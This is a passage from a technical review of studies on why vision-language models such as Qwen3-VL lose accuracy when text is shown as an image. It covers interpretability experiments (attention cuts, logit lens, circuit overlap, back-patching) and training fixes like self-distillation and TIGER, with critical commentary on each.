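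Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that inconsistency arises when text and image vectors occupy distinct regions, but the matching score doesn't measure this separation. An image of the word "tiger" counts as a full match if its similarity is 0.30 with the typed word and at most 0.29 with every other label. A model could therefore score 100 percent even if all its image vectors were far from its text vectors, as *Mind the Gap* described. The researchers leave it to future work to test for a causal link by training the vectors to be more similar and checking whether consistency rises.

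### When does the answer draw on the image?

Shi blocked attention in Qwen3-VL models that were answering questions about short passages. The block stopped the question and answer positions from attending to the passage in chosen layers, and Shi measured how much this lowered the log-probability of the model's correct answer. Shi then compared each drop with the drop from blocking every layer. If blocking every layer lowers the log-probability by 5, and blocking only the layers after layer 24 lowers it by 3, then the later layers account for 60 percent of the effect.

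The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, are almost the same for both inputs:

| Layers cut | Share of full effect, text | Share of full effect, image |
|---|---|---|
| All after 24 | 61% | 60% |
| All after 30 | 14% | 19% |
| All after 32 | 6% | 12% |

Shi also defined a window that excludes the early and late layers whose removal reduces the full effect by less than 10 percent. The median window runs from layer 14 to 30 for images and from 12 to 28 for text. The model therefore retrieves information from the passage at about the same depth in both formats. If the formats differ at this stage, the difference is more likely to be in what information the model retrieves.

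To see what the visual tokens contain, Shi used the logit lens, which applies the output head to hidden states from earlier layers. A word counts as decodable if it is among the five highest-scoring candidates at the visual token that covers it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the drawn words become decodable only from layer 24. The share of decodable words reaches half its peak at layer 30 and peaks at layers 32 to 34. Words from elsewhere in the same image appear among the top five about 2 percent of the time.

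Shi combines the two measurements. Cutting all layers after 30 removes 19 percent of the effect, so the other 81 percent must come from information that reached the answer earlier, before the characters had become words. This figure depends on treating the half-peak as the point when words form. If that point is instead layer 24, where the first words become decodable, the share is only about 40 percent.

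The calculation also assumes that contributions from different layers add up. Suppose a name from the image can reach the answer at either layer 20 or layer 32. Cutting the later layers would then have little effect because the name would already have arrived, so the calculation would understate how much those layers can contribute. Cutting all the layers up to 30 instead would show how much the late layers can supply by themselves.

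### What the logit lens may miss

The output head works with states from the last layer. An earlier layer could represent the same word along different directions, which later layers then convert into a form the output head can use. In that case, the word would be available to the model long before the lens detected it.

The lens misses some words. It works best when letters are 15 pixels tall, and even then it finds the drawn word at only 27 percent of visual tokens, though Qwen3-VL-8B transcribes most of the answers correctly at that size. A single vocabulary entry poorly describes a visual token that covers half a word or parts of two.

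Applying the lens to typed passages would be a useful check. A typed token identifies its word from the start, but its state in the later layers also has to help predict the next token. If the lens often failed to recover typed words too, its failure on an image would be weak evidence that the model hadn't recognized the word. Researchers could also train a small classifier at each layer to identify the word in the image from the hidden state, which would detect words that the output head can't.

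### Does lateness explain the errors?

Shi made the attention cuts only on questions that the model answered correctly. The 81 percent therefore applies only to correct answers, which means the model can still answer correctly when it takes information before the words are decodable.

Comparing models of different sizes gives no clear support for lateness either. The last column repeats each model's read-use gap with 15-pixel letters.

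| Model | Layers | Image window | Words reach half-peak | Taken before that layer | Read-use gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 10–22 | 23 | 79% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 12–30 | 27 | 61% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 14–30 | 30 | 81% | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 40–56 | 60 | 99% | 14.0 |

The words form earliest in the 4-billion-parameter model and latest in the 32-billion one, but the two models have almost identical accuracy gaps between text and image input. Four models that also differ in other ways are not enough to rule out a relationship between where the words form and the size of the gap. The 32-billion model's extra layers don't make the words form any sooner relative to the answer.

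Shi compared right and wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B on 253 questions whose answers the model could transcribe. Shi applied the lens to the visual tokens that show the answer, in the same run in which the model answered from the image. The answer's words were decodable at up to 17 percent of these tokens, and at the same layers, whether the model answered correctly or not. Other words from the image were decodable at up to 4 percent of the same tokens.

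The difference showed up at the position where the model produces its answer. There, the correct answer ranked in the top five at some layer in 98 percent of correct runs and 68 percent of incorrect ones. So in many failures, the correct answer was a leading candidate, but the model chose another. This fits the earlier finding that wrong answers are usually other names or numbers from the same passage. The images come before the questions in the prompt, so a visual token's state can't depend on the question, and the model has to select the answer at later positions.

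### Do text and images use the same components?

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the parts of a model that matter for a task in text with those that matter for the same task in pictures. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B on five tasks. Only the arithmetic task uses rendered text, with each image showing a calculation such as 56 + 14 in large black type on white. The other four replace words with photographs or drawn scenes, and the model must count objects, name the colour of an object in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, or judge a scene's mood.

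On arithmetic, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 99.2 percent with text to 67.6 with images, and Gemma's from 99.0 to 87.5. Pixtral scored 25.7 with text and 22.7 with images, so it could hardly do the task in either form. The study has no transcript condition, and misread digits could account for some of these losses.

A circuit is a small set of attention heads and neurons that can perform a task largely by themselves. To find one, the researchers paired each problem with another that has a different answer. They estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would drop if each component behaved as it does on the other problem, and ranked the components by this estimate. Then they actually made all but the top-ranked components behave that way. The circuit is the smallest set that preserves more than 80 percent of the preference.

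Nikankin and colleagues then divided each circuit by position into the data (the calculation or picture), the question about it, and the last position, where the answer begins. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components in the two circuits combined. For example, two circuits of 100 components that share 20 have an overlap of 20 ÷ 180, or 11 percent. After they corrected for chance, the average overlap was close to zero for the data, 12 percent for the question and 38 percent for the last position.

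The comparison lacks a natural baseline, so low overlap is limited evidence that the formats diverge. Typing "fifty-six plus fourteen" instead of "56 + 14" might also change many of the components. The researchers corrected for the overlap of random circuits, but that doesn't show how much two typed wordings would share.

They also swapped parts of the circuits between formats, which is a better test. Replacing the components that handle the question, or those at the last position, with their counterparts from the other format hardly affected performance, so the different components evidently do equivalent work. Swapping the components that process the data reduced performance to the level obtained with random components.

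The method may explain part of that last result. A text circuit can contain a neuron that acts only at the tens digit of the first number, and no image patch corresponds exactly to that position. The researchers therefore let the swapped components act at every data position, a cruder replacement than in the other two parts. Even so, the swaps suggest that the formats differ mainly in how the model processes the calculation or picture, and much less in how it handles the question.

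### Moving later states to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues found that the hidden states of visual tokens grow more similar to those of matching text in later layers. They suspected that this happens too late to help. To test this, they used back-patching, which means saving the visual states from a later layer in one run and inserting them at an earlier layer in a second run.

Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32 percent of the gap with text. Most of that average comes from tasks that don't use rendered text. Without Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on judging the mood of pictures, the average gain across the other 14 combinations of model and task is about 3.7 points.

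The reported gains are probably too high as well. The researchers tested hundreds of layer combinations for each model and task and reported the best, apparently using the same prompts for both steps, so some of the improvement will be due to chance. For Qwen2-VL-7B's arithmetic, the best source was layer 11 of 28, which is not a late layer.

As a control, they back-patched text prompts, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79 percent of cases. They conclude that back-patching helps images mainly by making their states more like those of text, and only secondarily through the extra processing. But Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma already solved 99 percent of the typed arithmetic problems, so back-patching could raise their accuracy on those problems by at most one percentage point.

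Shi tried the same kind of intervention on passages of rendered text and found no benefit. On 57 questions, moving Qwen3-VL-8B's visual states from layers 16–28 to layers 8–16 lowered accuracy in all 22 combinations tested, by 1.8 points (one question) to 21 points (12 questions). Choosing the best combination on the test questions should have favoured the method, but even that one lowered accuracy. Inserting states from layers 30–34, where the words are decodable, into layers 12–20 did more harm, lowering accuracy by 13.8 to 32.7 points on 254 questions.

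This doesn't refute the idea that words arrive too late. An early layer never receives states from layer 32 during training, so it may be unable to use them even if they encode the words clearly. Nikankin and colleagues give a similar explanation for why repeating their back-patching usually lowered accuracy. But the only test on whole passages of rendered text does not support back-patching as a remedy.

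### A subspace associated with reasoning

Lau and colleagues propose that a model can recognise the words in an image without fully using the reasoning it would apply to typed text. To measure this, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B each typed problem twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once without. For each prompt, they joined the last token's hidden states from all layers into one vector, then subtracted one of the two vectors for each problem from the other. The main directions in which these differences vary define what they call the reasoning subspace.

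For an image of a problem, they then calculated how much of the model's state lies in that subspace:

activation = ‖Ph‖ ÷ ‖h‖

Here h is the joined vector for the image prompt and Ph is its projection onto the subspace. For example, if h is (3, 4) and the subspace is the horizontal axis, Ph is (3, 0) and the activation is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

Activation of the subspace correlated with whether the model answered correctly, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.43, so it accounts for 14 to 18 percent of the variation in correctness. Even if the subspace doesn't help the model answer, this correlation could arise if easier problems both raise activation and get more right answers. Comparing the text and image versions of each problem would be more convincing. If the subspace does help, activation should drop most from text to image on the problems that the model solves only as text. The main results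 give activations only for images, so they don't show that typed problems activate the subspace more.

Lau and colleagues caution that their procedure doesn't identify the causes of reasoning. The subspace may partly reflect an intention to write out the working, since the two instructions differ on that point. In their tests, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote roughly as much from images as from text, so a lack of that intention would not explain its loss of accuracy on images.

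### Inserting a trained model's visual representations

Lau and colleagues' training method, TIGER, raised the average activation for images from 0.315 to 0.377. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the typed problems barely changed activation, from 0.315 to 0.317, but raised accuracy on images from 70.9 to 77.1 percent. Average activation therefore does not capture what fine-tuning improved.

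In a patching test, the researchers took the visual representations that a trained model computed for each MATH-500 image and inserted them into the original model, which then produced the answer.

| Source of the visual representations | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on correct text solutions | 74.0 |
| TIGER | 75.2 |

With TIGER's representations patched in, the original model came within half a point of the 75.5 percent it scored on typed text. The gain of 4.3 points is about 21 of the 500 problems. If the patch had changed the results on 60 problems, the standard error would be 1.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

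The patch changed the visual representations and left everything after them the same, so its 4.3-point gain is the most direct evidence on rendered problems that these representations limit accuracy. They don't explain all of the improvement, since the fully trained model gained 11.5 points to reach 82.4 percent. TIGER may also have improved the model's mathematics in general, which would raise its score on typed problems too.

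The test can't show why the new representations were better. They could make the digits easier to distinguish, group each number more clearly with its object, or activate the reasoning subspace more strongly. The second row of the table is evidence against the last explanation, since representations from the fine-tuned model added 3.1 points even though fine-tuning had hardly changed that model's activation of the subspace.

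### Comparing the accounts

These studies suggest three explanations for the loss of accuracy, which could all be partly true. Visual information may turn into words too late, pass through different components, or engage reasoning too weakly. The studies also used different tasks: Shi tested phrase lookup, Nikankin and colleagues a single calculation, and Lau and colleagues competition mathematics.

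Using different components for the two inputs can't by itself explain the loss in accuracy, because the swaps show that different components can do equivalent work. The explanation is more plausible when limited to the visual tokens, where it agrees with the patching test, in which better visual representations improved the answers of an otherwise unchanged model.

Logit lens results support the idea that words in an image become available to the model only in later layers. This delay would explain why a transcript helps, since typed words are available from the first layer. But it doesn't distinguish the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B gets right from those it gets wrong. If the delay does cause errors, another factor must determine which questions are affected, such as how many similar names the model has to choose between.

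The explanation that images engage reasoning only weakly has the least direct evidence, because nobody in these studies changed the activation of the subspace by itself. Researchers could test it by adding the missing component to the hidden states of image problems, which should raise accuracy, and removing it from those of typed problems, which should lower accuracy. As a control, they could make changes of the same size in random directions, since almost any disturbance to a hidden state can lower accuracy.

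## Can training remove the loss?

Training can remove most of the loss, at least on problems like those in the training set. After about two hours of training on one GPU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of GSM8K problems rose from 30.71 to 92.72 percent, within 1.4 points of its accuracy on typed text. Results on other benchmarks are harder to interpret, because a gap can also close when text accuracy falls, and some studies don't report text accuracy after training.

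### Self-distillation

Sun and colleagues trained models on their own solutions, a method called self-distillation:

1. The model solves problems from a training set as typed text.
2. The researchers discard every solution with a wrong final answer.
3. They draw each remaining problem as an image.
4. They train the model to write its saved solution when it receives the image.

For the baker's problem, the saved solution might be "6 × 18 = 108, and 108 − 75 = 33". Training on this solution makes the model more likely to write those steps when it sees the picture. Training on the answer 33 alone would not teach it to write the steps.

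The researchers used about 7,000 examples from either GSM8K or MMLU. They froze the vision encoder and adapted the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. I calculated the text scores marked with an asterisk in the table from the image score and the reported gap.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
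| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 93.56 → 94.09 | 30.71 → 92.72 | 62.85 → 1.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 78.44 → 75.49* | 71.01 → 72.70 | 7.43 → 2.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 78.44 → 72.20* | 71.01 → 71.73 | 7.43 → 0.47 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 59.83 → 75.16 | 33.93 → 68.00 | 25.90 → 7.16 |
| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 59.83 → 73.99 | 33.93 → 72.45 | 25.90 → 1.54 |

In the third row, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap closed mainly because its text accuracy fell by about 6 points. Its image accuracy rose by less than 1 point, so the last column alone makes the training look more successful than it was. The reported gaps have no sign, so the fall in text accuracy would be even larger if the image score had overtaken the text score. Either fall conflicts with Sun and colleagues' claim that all models kept or improved their text accuracy.

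InternVL3-8B shows the opposite pattern. Training on images of word problems raised its accuracy on typed MMLU questions by 15 points, although few of those questions resemble word problems. The model probably learned something about how to respond, such as following the instruction or setting out an answer. Its image score supports this, since typing the instruction brought the untrained model to 69.09 percent, slightly higher than training on GSM8K did.

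Qwen3-VL-8B also seems to have learned something that carries over between benchmarks, since training on MMLU alone cut its gap on GSM8K from 62.85 to 8.57 points. It most likely learned to write out its working, because its answers to images were very short before training. A step-by-step prompt might have much the same effect without training, so the untrained model with such a prompt would be a better baseline for measuring the 62-point gain.

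### Changing the encoder or the language model

Sun and colleagues also compared which part of Qwen3-VL-8B they adapted, using the GSM8K solutions.

| Part adapted | Solutions used | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 93.56 | 30.71 | 62.85 |
| Vision encoder | correct only | 93.25 | 85.29 | 7.96 |
| Language model | correct only | 94.09 | 92.72 | 1.37 |
| Both | correct only | 93.30 | 92.57 | 0.73 |
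| Both | all | 93.71 | 91.28 | 2.43 |

Adapting only the language model left the encoder's output for each image unchanged. That output must therefore have already contained enough information to solve nearly 93 percent of the problems, which rules out illegible images as the main cause of the original loss.

Training only the encoder recovered 87 percent of the lost accuracy, so the language model could already solve most of these problems from visual input. The new encoder may have made the digits clearer, or it may have altered the visual tokens so that the language model shows its working. Comparing transcripts and response lengths before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

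Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting the language model is the key factor. Adapting it worked better here, but that doesn't show that the language model caused the loss, because a mismatch between two parts can be fixed by changing either one. Each row of the comparison also comes from a single training run. The 0.15-point difference between adapting the language model and adapting both parts is two problems out of 1,319.

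The last two rows are weak evidence on whether the solutions need to be correct. The model solves about 94 percent of typed GSM8K test problems. If it does about as well on the training problems, only one solution in 16 would be wrong, and keeping those would be unlikely to do harm.

### Training on the problems a model misses

Lau and colleagues trained models that already wrote out their reasoning. Their method, TIGER, starts with about 45,000 typed mathematics problems that have checkable answers. The model attempts each problem once as text and once as an image, and the researchers keep only the problems it solves as text but gets wrong as an image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this left 3,401 problems.

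A single attempt in each format is a noisy test of whether the image makes a problem harder. If a model solves a problem 70 percent of the time in either format, it has a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent chance of getting the text right and the image wrong, so the problem could enter the training set even though the image does no harm.

TIGER then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each image, the model writes eight answers. A correct answer earns 0.9, and putting the answer in the required format earns another 0.1. The method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in its group:

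advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

For four answers to the baker's problem, all in the right format, the average reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.45.

| Answer | What went wrong | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | nothing | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | read 18 as 13 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 108 | didn't subtract | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 183 | added instead of subtracting | 0.1 | −0.5 |

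Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the other three. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong in the same format, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

Training didn't improve transcription. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 484 of the 500 MATH-500 images correctly both before and after training, and the other three models transcribed as many as before or four fewer. Training could have improved reading as well as reasoning, because the reward depends only on the final answer and its format, so a misread number can lower it just as a forgotten subtraction can.

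Lau and colleagues also trained InternVL3.5-1B on random problems from the same source. The model reached 44.0 percent on MATH-500 images, compared with 49.9 percent after training on the selected problems. They take this as evidence for targeting problems that the model can solve but misses from images. However, the selection also favours problems of middling difficulty, which suit GRPO because a group of sampled answers is more likely to include both right and wrong ones. A fairer control would use random problems that the model solves from images as often as it solves the selected ones.

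### Better mathematics or better use of images?

TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 images from 70.9 to 82.4 percent, above the 75.5 percent it had scored from text. As a control, the researchers trained each model on typed versions of the same problems with the same rewards. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500 images, except in the second column.

| Model | Text, before training | Image, before training | Image, after training on text | Image, after TIGER |
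|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 79.3 | 82.4 |

Training on text produced 8.4 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's 11.5-point gain, or 73 percent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require images, and the model may simply have become better at mathematics. TIGER's 3.1-point advantage over text training amounts to about 16 problems. If the two trained models' results differed on 60 problems, that advantage would be only twice its standard error.

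The other three models gained much more from training on images than from training on text. Text training accounts for 3 to 32 percent of their gains, and TIGER's advantage ranges from 6.3 to 12.9 points.

However, the control may understate what training on text can do. The researchers chose problems that the model had already solved from text, so in many groups every typed answer would be correct, and those groups would provide no training signal. If a model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, all eight answers will be right in 43 percent of groups. A stronger control would use typed problems that the model solves about as often as it solves the problems in TIGER's images.

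Some of the gain may also come from finishing more responses within the 2,048-token limit. The limit applied in training too, and an unfinished response normally earns no reward. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the longest responses of the four models, and TIGER shortened its average response on images from 985 to 889 tokens. Learning to finish sooner would raise accuracy on both text and images.

We would need each trained model's accuracy on text problems to know how much of the gap remains. Lau and colleagues don't report it in their main tables or appendix. They compare image accuracy after training with text accuracy before training. With TIGER, Qwen3-VL-8B's image accuracy is 82.4 percent. If training also raised its text accuracy to 87 percent, the gap would still be 4.6 points, the same as before training. If text accuracy rose only to 82.4 percent, there would be no gap.

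Results for three other models suggest that gains from reinforcement learning don't automatically close the gap between text and image scores. Other groups used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning, producing R1-OneVision, Vision-SR1 and Perception-R1. These models still scored 3.9 to 4.8 points lower on MATH-500 when the problems were shown as images instead of text, compared with 5.5 points lower for the original model. Further training with TIGER raised their image scores by 5.3 to 18.8 points, again without text scores for comparison.

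### Evidence from geometry diagrams

TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, from 54.5 to 65.8 percent, although TIGER's training images contained no diagrams. Training on text raised the average only to 57.5 percent.

The benchmark presents each problem in several versions. The question is part of the picture in the vision-only version and typed in the vision-dominant version, where much of the information is still in the diagram. The difference in accuracy between these two versions is close to a text-image gap, though they don't match as exactly as typed text and an image of the same text.

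| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Typed question | Question in the picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 36.9 | 18.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on text | 58.8 | 39.2 | 19.6 |
| Imitating correct text solutions | 58.5 | 51.4 | 7.1 |
| TIGER | 64.5 | 59.0 | 5.5 |

Training on text improved both scores by 2 to 3 points and left the difference about the same. Training on images cut the difference by more than 11 points with either method. This is the study's best evidence that training on images does more than improve a model's mathematics, but it comes from only one model. The other three had differences of less than 4 points before training, and their MathVerse averages rose by only 2.9 to 4.9 points.

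The method in the third row is nearly the same as self-distillation. The model imitates its own correct text solutions, but only on the selected problems. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 images by 1.3 to 12.9 points across the four models. Those gains are far smaller than the 62 points on GSM8K, as we would expect if most of the GSM8K gain came from teaching a model to show its working.

Imitation also transferred less reliably to other benchmarks than reinforcement learning did. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's scores by 2.7 points on MathVision and 6.5 on EMMA, which both combine pictures with reasoning, while TIGER raised them by 4.1 and 5.7 points. The source of the solutions also matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MATH-500 images rose from 58.3 to 59.6 percent after it imitated its own solutions, but fell to 57.4 percent when it imitated solutions supplied with the dataset instead.

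TIGER's gains were smaller on tasks further from mathematics. Across four benchmarks of general picture questions, college subjects, charts and spatial relations, the four models gained an average of 0.9 to 2.3 points. These benchmarks have no matched text versions, so they can't measure any change in the gap between text and image accuracy.

### Does exposure to rendered text suffice?

Shi describes three 2026 methods from other groups that train models on rendered text for different purposes. SimpleOCR trains models on questions drawn as images and, according to Shi, removes a gap between the models' capabilities and their performance on such questions. SPIRAL trains a model to process images of text more like typed text, and CAPS applies self-distillation to compressed documents. Shi gives no matched text and image scores for these methods, so it isn't clear how their effects compare with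 those of self-distillation or TIGER.

Glyph is a better-documented case, because its developers trained it to work from long rendered documents. It still lost 11.2 points on QuALITY in tests by Ge, answering 79.29 percent of questions correctly from text and 68.07 percent from images. If a lack of practice caused the loss, Glyph should have lost little. Kimi-K3, which has no disclosed training of this kind, lost only about 2 points at almost the same compression.

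That comparison is somewhat unfair to Glyph. Ge chose the font size and image width for the other models based on their accuracy on QuALITY, but used the official settings for Glyph. Glyph is also a much smaller model than Kimi-K3. Its result shows that extensive training on rendered text doesn't guarantee a small loss, but it doesn't show whether the training helped. To find out, we would need to test the model Glyph started from on the same articles in both formats.

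Comparing Glyph's score from images with a different model's score from text can hide its loss. On LongBench, Glyph scored 49.76 from images, while GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M scored 49.79 from text. Glyph is therefore competitive with that model, but these scores don't show that it works equally well from images and text.

Shi found no read-use gap in Glyph, which is consistent with the QuALITY result. The gap compares a model's accuracy on images with its accuracy on its own transcripts of them, so a model with no gap can still do worse from images than from the original typed text. QuALITY also uses whole articles and includes questions whose evidence Glyph may have misread. The read-use gap leaves out such questions.

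Shi argues that Glyph's lack of a read-use gap doesn't come from its training on rendered text, because GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking has no gap either. Shi calls that model Glyph's base, but Ge says the base is GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, which would make the Thinking model a sibling of Glyph. The comparison still shows that a model can lack a read-use gap without Glyph's training.
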